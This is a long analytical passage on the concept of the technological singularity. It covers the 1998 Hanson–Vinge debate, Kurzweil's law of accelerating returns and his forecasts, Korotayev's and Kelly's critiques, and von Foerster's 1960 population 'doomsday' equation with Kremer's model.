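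The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much to examine the idea properly, so he organised a debate about Vinge's version alone. He reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people and 13 sent comments. Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' email list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Eight of the commentators appear in a later version, Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

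In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points. He thought that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He noticed that people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human, while Hanson's commentators more often attacked the claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

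Hanson attacked this view most directly. Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and people also have general languages and sciences of the mind. A creature capable of abstract thought might understand much greater minds in outline, if only slowly. Groups of people can also understand things that no single member does. Hanson expected the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead one looks, as it always has, and saw no sign of a point where prediction suddenly fails.

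Damien Sullivan, another commentator, compared a person and a superhuman mind to an old computer and a new one. The new machine has more memory and works faster, but the old one can do the same calculations given enough time. The weakness of this comparison is that people have limited time, so something a person could understand in principle may still take too long in practice. If a chess machine examines 200 million positions a second, a person checking one position a second would need about 380 years to follow a single minute of its search.

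Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had found a more moderate view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. On that view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with a far larger unconscious part beneath it. Such a creature would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. People might understand its decisions but not what led to them.

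Other commentators were more concerned with the pace of the change, its consequences or the word itself:

| Commentator | Comment | Vinge's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gregory Benford | Something always resists runaway growth. Most people would not take part, and those who did would still depend on them physically. | Superhumans would probably soon have their own infrastructure. |
| Max More | Human-level AI might not lead quickly to superintelligence, and the economy and institutions would slow its effects. | A very fast transition is more likely, though a slow one would be much safer. |
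| Michael Nielsen | Superhuman machines might not dominate human life. | People and superhumans could plausibly coexist, as people and bacteria do. |
| Peter McCluskey | The word encourages apocalyptic thinking, and "the transcendence" might be better. | The word does wrongly suggest infinity, and the alternative is attractive despite its religious associations. |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | The singularity is both good and inevitable. | The view is appealing, but many successful ideologies have also paired "good" with "inevitable". |

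Hanson was dissatisfied and concluded that Vinge's concept meant little more than that superhumans would bring big changes. He thought the real disagreement was about timing. Most people would accept that humanity's descendants might become hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge thought this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machine.

### Details, broad outcomes and total ignorance

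"Unpredictable" can mean that nobody can foresee the details of the future, that nobody can foresee even its broad outcomes, or that nobody can say anything about it at all. Much of the dispute comes from writers using an argument about details to support one of the stronger claims.

#### Details

Vinge's argument is sound for predictions of detail. A chess player can't foresee every move of a much stronger engine but can be almost sure of losing to it. Under the chess rating system, an engine rated 800 points higher than its opponent should score about 99% of the available points.

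People may also be able to understand a move that they couldn't predict. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, Manheim points out that people can follow most of the games of AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, because it still plays chess. He is less sure about the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo played a famously strange 37th move against a leading professional. The move may have been beyond human concepts, or it may have belonged to a new style that people can learn. Manheim thinks whether people can understand such moves may depend on the field, since some fields may be too simple for even an unlimited intelligence to do anything incomprehensible.

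#### Broad outcomes

A chess player can easily predict the result of a game against an engine because the player knows the rules and that the engine is designed to win. To forecast the result of superhuman intelligence in the same way, people would need to know its limits and goals. Kurzweil assumes that such outcomes are predictable when he forecasts developments for specific dates in the decades after superhuman AI.

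Nielsen, a physicist, argued in 1998 that people already know some of the limits. Faster-than-light signals would make it possible to send messages into the past, so they are very probably impossible for any mind. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. They found a limit on all future technology without knowing what that technology would be. Computer scientists have also proved that certain problems have no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could attain. Those goals also count against the guess in *Marooned in Realtime*.

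These limits exclude some futures, but they don't help much with the questions people care about most. No law of physics determines whether human beings survive or who governs them, and Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future social and political institutions.

In his essay for the discussion, Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to have whatever values its creators gave it and to keep the most basic ones, since greater intelligence alone would give it no reason to change them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold when they built it and work out what each would lead to. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because once events were on one of these courses, they would follow it to the end.

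The method gives conditional predictions. If the builders wanted as much pleasure as possible and passed that value on to the machine, the world would move toward whatever arrangement of matter produced the most pleasure. Bostrom admitted that people might not be able to calculate that arrangement or imagine living in it. He also recognised that the builders might give the machine the wrong values by accident, in which case the list of human values would be a poor guide to the outcome.

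If several superintelligences competed for energy and materials, some of their behaviour could be predictable even if nobody knew their values. Whatever each one wanted, it would need resources, and any that neglected to acquire them would lose ground to the rest. Bostrom thought that economics would predict part of their behaviour for this kind of reason, although he suspected that there might be only one superintelligence. He was more confident that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a considerable fraction of the speed of light. This prediction is untested, but it is a definite claim about what would happen after the singularity.

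#### Total ignorance

Anyone who holds that nothing can be said about the future after superhuman intelligence can't consistently say that it will be strange, dangerous or wonderful. Bostrom argued that if people couldn't foresee any effect of their present actions on that future, they would have no reason to try to bring it about in one way rather than another.

Bostrom had objected to this use of the word a year earlier, in the email *Re: Black Goo*. He proposed calling the unpredictable kind of event "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for a runaway change, whether or not people could predict its result. He hoped the new name would discourage people from using the idea as an excuse to stop thinking. Hanson made a similar complaint in 1998, when he called the word "unknowable" a mental block and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for analysing the posthuman world.

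Vinge did not defend those fans. He wrote that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans and that, if the transition was gradual, it was "a matter of life and death that we do so". In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, a message to the email list during the open discussion, he added that his two points left the form of the posthuman environment completely open. He also ranked several routes to the singularity by likelihood, though he called the exercise foolish.

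Even people who seemed to reject all inquiry into the posthuman world could mean something weaker. In July 1998 Hanson accused two members of the list of rejecting such inquiry, and he offered his own paper as an example of what mathematics could predict. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, praised the paper's reasoning but objected that it relied on unsupported assumptions about how a superintelligence would be built and what would motivate it. Hanson could try to meet that objection with better evidence, which he could not do if the posthuman world were unknowable.

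### Felten's objection about infinity

The computer scientist Ed Felten made a different criticism in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He considered whether the rate of improvement in machine intelligence could become infinite, which would require ever shorter doubling times. Computing capacity had doubled about 33 times in roughly fifty years, an increase of about ten billion times, but its doubling time had stayed at 18 months. Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity. He also pointed out that a quantity can grow faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date, as 2 raised to the power t² does.

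In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano disputed Felten's claim that almost nothing grows faster than exponentially. He noted that annual population growth had risen over the long run from 0.001% to 1%. He agreed that such acceleration must eventually stop, but thought most people would call it a singularity if growth rates rose much further.

Felten's argument works against the mathematical image but doesn't refute the idea of a prediction horizon. His post begins by describing the singularity as change too rapid for people to understand, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. Vinge had already told McCluskey that the suggestion of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) said he meant a place where "some regularity property is lost".

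Even when a function stays finite, a rule that works on one side of a point can give wrong answers on the other. The absolute value of x, for example, is 3 when x is −3, 2 when x is −2 and 1 when x is −1. Someone who knew only these values would expect the line to keep falling and reach −3 when x is 3. But the line turns upward at zero, so the value when x is 3 is also 3.

### Whether the horizon recedes

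Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's commentators, thought that the singularity recedes as we approach it, like the horizon. He preferred the term "concept horizon", which implies an observer and a changing position. He also thought that for most people the singularity had already arrived, since they had no useful model of how their own civilisation was developing. By this standard, singularities are common. Vinge recalled a man at a 1982 AI conference who believed that one version, in which people and their technology form a single larger organism, had happened centuries ago.

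If useful forecasts always reach about twenty years ahead, the horizon moves forward with time and nobody ever reaches it. Vinge tied his wall to the arrival of superhuman intelligence, so it gets closer as that event approaches. If the event happened in 2030, the wall would have been 37 years away in 1993 and 25 years away in 2005, and would be four years away in 2026. Researchers could look for this difference by checking whether long-range technology forecasts have begun to fail sooner than they used to.

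Vinge's later statements allow that some people could follow events through the singularity. In 2005 he described what lies beyond it as "less knowable/predictable than before", which makes unpredictability a matter of degree. He also thought that a soft takeoff might take years, and that people might disagree about when it began and ended. During it, researchers who used technology to increase their own intelligence might be able to keep up. Sullivan had made a related point in 1998. He saw no reason why the people at the leading edge of progress should suddenly lose track of what they were doing, since they constantly revise their ideas.

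On this account, the limit of prediction depends on who is predicting. Vinge thought the closest comparison was with the rise of humankind among the animals. A chimpanzee doesn't come to understand human society by living through its development, because its mind isn't capable of it. If human understanding has a similar biological limit, the limit of prediction would stay fixed for people who remained as they are and move back for those who enhanced their minds. It would be sharpest in a hard takeoff, which Vinge thought might last less than 100 hours, because hardly anyone would have time to revise their model of the world, let alone enhance their own mind.

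## The view that accelerating technology is the singularity

Ray Kurzweil treats self-improving machines and an unpredictable future as results of a much older trend, the acceleration of technology. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". This definition does not require any quantity to become infinite. He expects growth to stay finite but become so steep that it looks vertical to anyone whose mind is still purely biological.

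### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. The reasoning in Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, has five steps:

1. People use the tools from one stage of technology to build the next. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, for example.
2. Better tools make the work quicker, so technology improves exponentially.
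3. As a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, people spend more on improving it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises.
4. Any single method, or paradigm, eventually runs out of room. Its progress follows an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, steepens and then flattens.
5. When one paradigm flattens, inventors switch to another, and the overall growth continues.

Kurzweil applies the same law to biology. In *What's Your Law?* (2004), he writes that evolution produced people, and that people produced technology and now use it to produce better technology.

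Computing is Kurzweil's main example. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 bought on 49 twentieth-century machines. The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and chips. Moore's Law describes only the chips. He expected it to end by 2019, when three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over.

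Kurzweil's graph of computing power per dollar curved upward even on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line. It had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

Kurzweil explained the curve with a short model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that a computer's power is proportional to W. If computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, then dW/dt = kW, and growth is exponential. If N, the amount people spend on computing, also grows exponentially, then dW/dt = kNW, and the growth rate kN keeps rising. He calls this double exponential growth. It is faster than exponential growth but, unlike hyperbolic growth, remains finite at every date.

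Kurzweil's model leaves out the problem Thorstad stressed, that ideas get harder to find. Under the model, the chip industry's growing research spending should have made the doublings come faster, but it only kept them regular.

Kurzweil's later figures also suggest that the rate has stopped rising. The formula he fitted to the twentieth-century data implies a doubling time of about eleven months by 2024. His book of that year, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives sixteen months, according to the key points in Live Forever Club's *The Singularity is Nearer*. In remarks collected on the page *Ray Kurzweil*, he cites a 75-quadrillion-fold gain since 1939, which is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every eighteen months. He told the radio programme Science Friday that the gains form a straight line on this kind of graph, which would mean steady exponential growth without the upward curve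 of 2001.

Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade. On that basis, he expects the twenty-first century to contain roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He wrote in 2005 that people would make twenty years' worth of progress by 2014, and the same amount in the seven years after that.

In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess kept halving the time needed for each twentieth century's worth of progress. After about 27 years, that time would fall to eight hours, which he considers absurd. But Kurzweil's law doesn't imply endless halving, which is hyperbolic growth. If the speed of progress doubles every ten years, successive blocks of twenty years' progress at the initial speed take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the eight-hour century arrives after about 144 years.

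### The dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his description of human-level AI as AI that can "do everything that any human being can do".

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity as an extension of hardware trends combined with a guess about how much machine computation would disrupt society. Kurzweil estimated that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. People were already spending more than $100 billion a year on computation, and at that rate a year's purchases in the early 2030s would provide 10²⁵ calculations per second, about a twentieth of his 2001 estimate for all human brains combined.

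Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on his judgement of how much computation is enough for the singularity, not on any feature of the curve. Even on his 2001 formula, computing power per dollar would be doubling about every eight months in 2045, which is fast but far from vertical.

*The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps the law and both dates (Sarosiek, 2025, *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*), but Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* reports that Kurzweil now places the singularity some time in the 2040s. He now puts more emphasis on people merging with machines. A passage quoted in Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer* describes the event of about 2045 as the building of brain–computer interfaces that add "layers of virtual neurons" to the brain. His figures for the resulting gain in intelligence vary widely. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him predicting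 a billionfold gain by 2045, while the 2024 book's website, The Singularity Is Nearer, gives the figure as a millionfold.

### How the forecasts have fared

Several of Kurzweil's forecasts are now due or nearly due. The first five in the table come from the 2001 essay and the 2005 book, and the last comes from the 2024 book.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers read documents and model what they have read | 2010s | Language models do this, though they became widely useful only in the early 2020s |
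| Effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | AI does much intellectual work, but not by copying the brain |
| A detailed understanding of how every region of the brain works | About 2025 | Neuroscientists do not have one |
| A computer passes the Turing test, in which it must pass for a person in conversation | 2029 | Chatbots can pass ordinary versions |
| Machines make almost any product from cheap raw materials | 2020s | No such machines exist |
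| Vertical farms make food far cheaper, and 3D printing ends housing shortages | Late 2020s | Neither has happened |

The forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looks much more plausible than it once did. Kurzweil recalls that several hundred AI experts met at Stanford in 2000 to discuss it, and most thought human-level AI would take a hundred years. Experts continued to underestimate progress. *We Are the Borg*, The American Scholar's review of the 2024 book, recounts that in 2014 the cognitive scientist Tomaso Poggio thought computers were at least twenty years from being able to interpret images, and that Google released a program that could do it a month later.

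AI still can't do everything a person can, as the failures of OpenAI's research agents show. Kurzweil doesn't think AI has reached that point either. In a podcast interview quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he predicted that people "really won't be convinced in 2026". Wink writes in *The Singularity is Nearer* that Kurzweil has also bet that AI will pass a stricter Turing test by 2029.

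His forecasts about medicine and manufacturing have done worse. In the 2024 book he expected diligent people to reach "longevity escape velocity" by around 2030, meaning that medicine would add at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes. *By 2032, we will defeat aging* (Gefen, 2026) reports that he now says about 2032, so the goal is still six years away, as it was in 2024. Most of the relevant research is at an early stage, in cells, animals or small human studies.

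The law of accelerating returns has worked best where the product is itself computation. Sam Kean, reviewing for The American Scholar, offers an explanation: "There's no Moore's Law for tomatoes." Crops need time to grow however fast farmers process information, and researchers have to test drugs on living bodies.

In Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who calls Kurzweil his mentor, says Kurzweil's predictions have been 86% accurate. Such a score depends on which forecasts one counts and how generously one judges them. Sarosiek complains that Kurzweil has not satisfactorily explained the dates he missed.

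In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil and joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. The joke fits predictions about longevity better than those about AI, because Kurzweil has kept his AI date at 2029 since 1999, and it is now three years away instead of thirty.

### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

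Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as evidence that evolution and technology have accelerated exponentially for billions of years.

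He drew another version from a list by the physicist Theodore Modis, who had combined thirteen earlier lists. Some of Modis's milestones show what the straight line means:

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years until the next milestone | Gap as a share of the time before 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
| First complex cells | 2 billion | 1 billion | 50% |
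| First mammals | 210 million | 71 million | 34% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 | 55% |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 56% |
| Modern physics, radio and cars | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The gap between milestones is usually about half the time remaining before 2000. If x years remain, milestones therefore arrive at a rate of about 2/x per year. That rate grows without limit as x approaches zero, so the curve is hyperbolic. Exponential growth would appear as a bend on this chart.

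### Korotayev's re-analysis

Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar who studies long-term patterns in history, was the first to fit a formula of this kind to the chart. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted each gap into a rate of milestones per year, y, and looked for the curve and end date that best matched Modis's list. The result was:

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

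Here t is the calendar year. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years in AD 29 and one per century in 1829. At the end of 2026 it gives about one a year, and in 2029 the rate becomes infinite.

Korotayev was surprised that Kurzweil had not noticed this. A few pages after the chart, Kurzweil's book explains mathematical singularities with a graph of 1/x, which has the same shape. Yet Kurzweil still called the acceleration exponential and wrote that growth would stay finite. If his chart is right, the acceleration is faster than his law allows, and the pattern must break down around 2029, sixteen years before the date he predicted for the singularity.

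Korotayev reads that date as a turning point after which change slows down. He doesn't expect progress to become infinite, or even to speed up enormously, around then. World population followed the same kind of curve until the early 1970s and then fell below it, decades before the date at which the curve would have become infinite. He thinks technology and the economy have begun to slow in the same way. His reading is the inflexion-point meaning in Sandberg's list and is nearly the opposite of Kurzweil's.

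The formula's failure would not by itself show that change must slow down, because progress could continue at a steady exponential rate instead of a hyperbolic one. Korotayev's evidence for a slowdown must therefore come from elsewhere, and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed is evidence against one, at least in one field.

The formula's fit is also less impressive than it seems. It explains 99.9% of the variation in the rates, but the rates differ by a factor of more than 100 million, so a gap between milestones twice as long as the formula predicts hardly lowers that percentage. The predicted date of an infinite rate depends mostly on the last few milestones. Taken one at a time, the four most recent gaps imply dates of 2106, 2032, 2003 and 2042.

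### Choosing the milestones

Any such list depends on its author's judgement. Modis counts the first orangutan as a milestone and combines the invention of zero, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests into one. People also know more about recent events and divide them more finely. A list that becomes steadily more detailed towards the present would produce Kurzweil's line even if change had never accelerated.

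Kurzweil replies that the line doesn't depend on his selection of events. He combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the points formed a thicker band with the same slope. Combining lists addresses the quirks of individual authors, but it can't remove a bias they all share.

Korotayev had serious doubts about the milestones too, but he changed his mind after seeing a second list, which the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently from entirely different sources. Only one event has about the same name and date on both lists, yet Panov's list gives almost the same formula, with an end date of 2027. The agreement is striking, though Panov could have shared the bias towards recent events. Panov's own method had given an end date of 2004 for the same list.

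Modis drew a different conclusion from the data than Kurzweil did. He believes that complexity was growing fastest around 2000 and will grow more slowly from then on, as in the second half of an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil's general answer to such arguments is step 5 of his law, in which each paradigm follows an S-curve but a new one takes over. He expects no final limit on computation during this century.

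Past data can't easily settle this, because the early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. A quantity that has reached 5% of its ceiling is still growing at 95% of its original percentage rate. The timing of the next milestones could help. After the internet and the human genome, which Modis dates to 1995, Korotayev's formula gives milestones around 2012, 2020, 2024 and late 2026. If the gaps between milestones instead stopped shrinking in 2000, the next milestone is due around 2040.

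A supporter of the formula could cite the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition and the 2020 language model GPT-3, but nobody can yet say whether either ranks with agriculture or printing.

### Kelly's argument that the singularity is always near

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, thinks the steep part of the curve is an illusion. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that an exponential curve always seems about to shoot upward at the point where the observer stands. If a quantity doubles every decade, the last ten years account for half the height of any ordinary graph of it, whether the graph ends in 1900, 2000 or 2100. Extending the graph by a few decades makes the part that looked vertical look nearly flat.

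An exponential curve has no knee, because where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph. This is a sound objection to Kurzweil's claim in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", after which growth becomes explosive.

Kelly also applied the argument to the Countdown chart. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended its line to the present and found that it put the singularity there. Kelly thought Benjamin Franklin would have found the same if he had drawn the chart in 1800. Kelly, like Kurzweil, took the line to be exponential. If it is a hyperbola, it has a fixed end date, and Franklin's chart should have pointed to about 2029, as Korotayev's does. If the line comes from a bias towards recent events, charts drawn later should give later dates.

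Korotayev mentions several earlier attempts to calculate the date, and most of them support Kelly. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams got 1921 from one method and 2025 from another. In 2001, Sergey Grinchenko got 1981, and in 2003, Panov presented his result of 2004. All of these dates except 2025 fall within about twenty years of the calculation.

Kelly also argues in his essay, without relying on curves, that people can't perceive a shift to a new level of organisation while they are living through it. The first people to speak would not have noticed that they were inventing language, and only later generations could see how much had changed.

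In 2026 a reader objected that a phase transition has nothing to do with how fast anything grows. Water that cools at a steady rate still turns to ice at a definite temperature. Similarly, a society could reorganise itself suddenly while technology improved smoothly, and no graph of the improvement would show when. Kelly agreed and replied that the older idea of the singularity had been a phase transition, and that he and others had confused it with the intelligence explosion that was supposed to cause it. He now thinks a phase transition could happen "any day now".

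## The view that the singularity is a date on a growth curve

Kurzweil expected growth to stay finite, but other writers have taken the mathematical metaphor literally and calculated the date on which a growth curve would become infinite. The best-known of these dates, Friday 13 November 2026, has just passed. The calculation used records of world population and had nothing to do with machines.

### How a curve reaches infinity on a date

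In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in direct proportion to the size of the population, N, so the number of people added each year is proportional to N times N:

dN/dt = aN²

Here a is a constant. The easiest way to find the curve is to follow 1/N, which shrinks as N grows. Dividing both sides of the equation by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year. A quantity that falls steadily must reach zero on some definite date, T. At an earlier time t it has T − t years of falling left, so 1/N = a(T − t). Turning this upside down gives the hyperbola:

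N = C / (T − t), where C = 1/a

N becomes infinite when 1/N reaches zero, which makes T the finite-time singularity.

On this curve, the annual growth rate is 1/(T − t), so the growth rate alone gives the time remaining. A population growing by 1% a year has 100 years left, and one growing by 2% has 50. The growth rate has to keep rising for the date to stay fixed. If growth is still 2% after a decade, the calculation again gives 50 years, so the date is now ten years later.

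If growth is proportional to N raised to any power above one, the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, though a power of 1.1 takes longer than a power of two. A power of exactly one gives exponential growth. To find out whether history has followed such a curve, researchers therefore ask whether growth rates have risen as the population or the economy got bigger.

### The doomsday equation

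Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, as it does for fruit flies competing for food in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) proposed in *Doomsday* that people are different because they can communicate, which lets them form coalitions until humanity as a whole resembles a single player in a game against nature. Each additional person may then make survival easier for everyone, and the growth rate rises with the population.

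To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and calculated which constants fitted them best. The result was:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent of 0.99 is so close to one that the curve is almost exactly a simple hyperbola. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, over a period that included several technological revolutions.

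For 1960, the time remaining is 66.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99, this becomes 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.79 billion. The same calculation for later years gives:

| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
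| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

Under the formula, the world population would have passed 8.3 billion in 2004. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, gives that figure as the population in 2026.

In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues thought that technology would keep feeding everyone, as it had for a hundred generations, but that people would run out of room. "They will be squeezed to death," they wrote of their great-great-grandchildren. Most others who worried about population at the time expected famine. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* introduced von Foerster as the latest prophet of human extinction, though one who relied on equations rather than visions.

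#### The joke in the date

The calculated date of 2026.87 had an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way, so the range ran from spring 2021 to spring 2032. Even without that uncertainty, two decimal places can't identify a day, because every date from 12 to 16 November 2026 rounds to 2026.87. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026) that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

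The equation is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If doomsday moves to 2032 and the other constants stay the same, the formula gives 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the real number.

Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that earlier rulers could have made the same forecast from the population figures of their times. Charlemagne would have been within 300 years of the right date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. By 1960, they thought, forecasters could come within about ten. Each of those errors is between about an eighth and a quarter of the time then remaining, so the forecasts improved mostly because the date was closer.

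The formula also fails when run backwards, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and colleagues pointed this out but treated it lightly, explaining that their assumption about communication would not hold so far back.

#### When the formula stopped working

The equation predicted world population well for three decades. In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says its forecasts looked remarkably accurate until about 1993, when population began to fall behind them. According to the abstract of *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms found population still ahead of the curve in 1994, which he gave as the halfway point between the equation's publication and its doomsday. The two accounts differ by only a year or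 so, and estimates of world population are not precise enough to show which is right.

But the assumption behind the equation had failed much earlier. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) points out that world population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year. The formula requires a growth rate that never stops rising, and by the mid-1970s the real rate had fallen below the one it required. Nobody could see this in the total, because population was already about half a billion ahead of the curve, which took nearly twenty years to catch up.

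This explains some confident reports from that period. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists his 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was accurate, but by then population was growing by less than 2% a year, and the formula needed 2.5%. The growth rate is therefore a better first check than the total on whether a hyperbola still holds.

The doubling times show the same break. By the formula, Shendruk reports, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, gives the real dates:

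| World population | Year reached | Years since the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1805 | More than 300 |
| 2 billion | 1926 | 121 |
| 4 billion | 1974 | 48 |
| 8 billion | 2022 | 48 |

If world population had grown hyperbolically, its last doubling would have taken about half as long as the one before. Instead, the two doublings took equally long, as they would under exponential growth, and growth has been slowing since. According to Hart, the best current estimates are that population will peak at 10.3 billion late this century.

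#### The verdicts of 2026

*Science* marked the anniversary with an article by Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026). Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who knew von Foerster, objected to it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). Rocha argues that Birchenall recognises the model's originality, successes and final failure, but overlooks that the original paper was tongue-in-cheek. He says he discussed the paper with von Foerster, who had wanted to show that extrapolating the behaviour of a self-regulating system is hopeless, and to get people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

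The 1960 paper supports Rocha's reading of it as a call to action. It ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. The paper is less clearly a joke about extrapolation, because von Foerster and colleagues wrote with "considerable confidence" that technology would feed humanity for at least three more generations, and their only evidence was that it had always done so.

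Cohen, in Gibbs, criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the paper considers it. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that a stable population would require a birth rate of about half the 1960 level and an average family of just over two children. The birth rate has since fallen from 32 per thousand people to 16, and the average number of children per woman from five to 2.2, by Hart's figures. These are almost exactly the changes they had calculated were needed. They had expected such changes to be extraordinarily difficult to bring about, and they mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on large families. Some governments did use compulsion, China's above all, but birth rates fell in most countries without it.

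Another problem is that the date moves easily. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post with an interactive version of the model, lets readers change the model's constants. According to the post, the curve still fits reasonably well with doomsday near 2100 and a power of 1.17 instead of 0.99. A reader judging the fit by eye could accept either of two dates more than seventy years apart.

### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

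Von Foerster and colleagues said little about how communication makes populations grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which covers one million BC to 1990. His argument relies on people being able to share an idea without using it up. If one farmer invents a better plough, every other farmer can copy it, so a population with twice as many inventors gets twice as many inventions for everyone.

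In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population.
2. For most of history, better technology produced more food, and more food allowed more people to survive. Living standards stayed near subsistence, and population rose in step with technology.
3. The growth rate of population was therefore also proportional to the population.

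Step 3 is the equation dN/dt = aN², so Kremer's reasoning leads to von Foerster's curve and explains why the growth rate should rise.

On the hyperbola, every doubling of the population takes the same number of person-years, about 124 billion with von Foerster's constant. A population of five million needed about 18,000 years to live that many person-years, and a population of two billion needed about 45. The physicist Brandon Carter similarly observes in *Doomsday Revisited* (2022) that the number of people involved in each doubling has stayed roughly constant, at around ten billion. If people produce ideas at a steady rate, each doubling also took about the same number of ideas.

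Kremer found that population growth had risen with population over most of the period. He also compared groups of people who were cut off from one another some twelve thousand years ago, when the ice sheets melted and the seas rose. The groups lived on land areas of very different sizes, so they had very different numbers of potential inventors. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The people of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out. Kremer's theory implies this order, although five cases are few, and the places also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

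Step 2 stopped holding when birth rates fell. Once people became rich enough, they stopped using extra income to have more children, so better technology raised living standards instead of population. Kremer included this change in his model, so it doesn't refute him, but it means the curve no longer reaches infinity at a finite date. If the number of inventors stays constant, step 1 implies that technology grows at a constant rate, and therefore exponentially. If new ideas also get harder to find, as Thorstad argues, that rate will fall.

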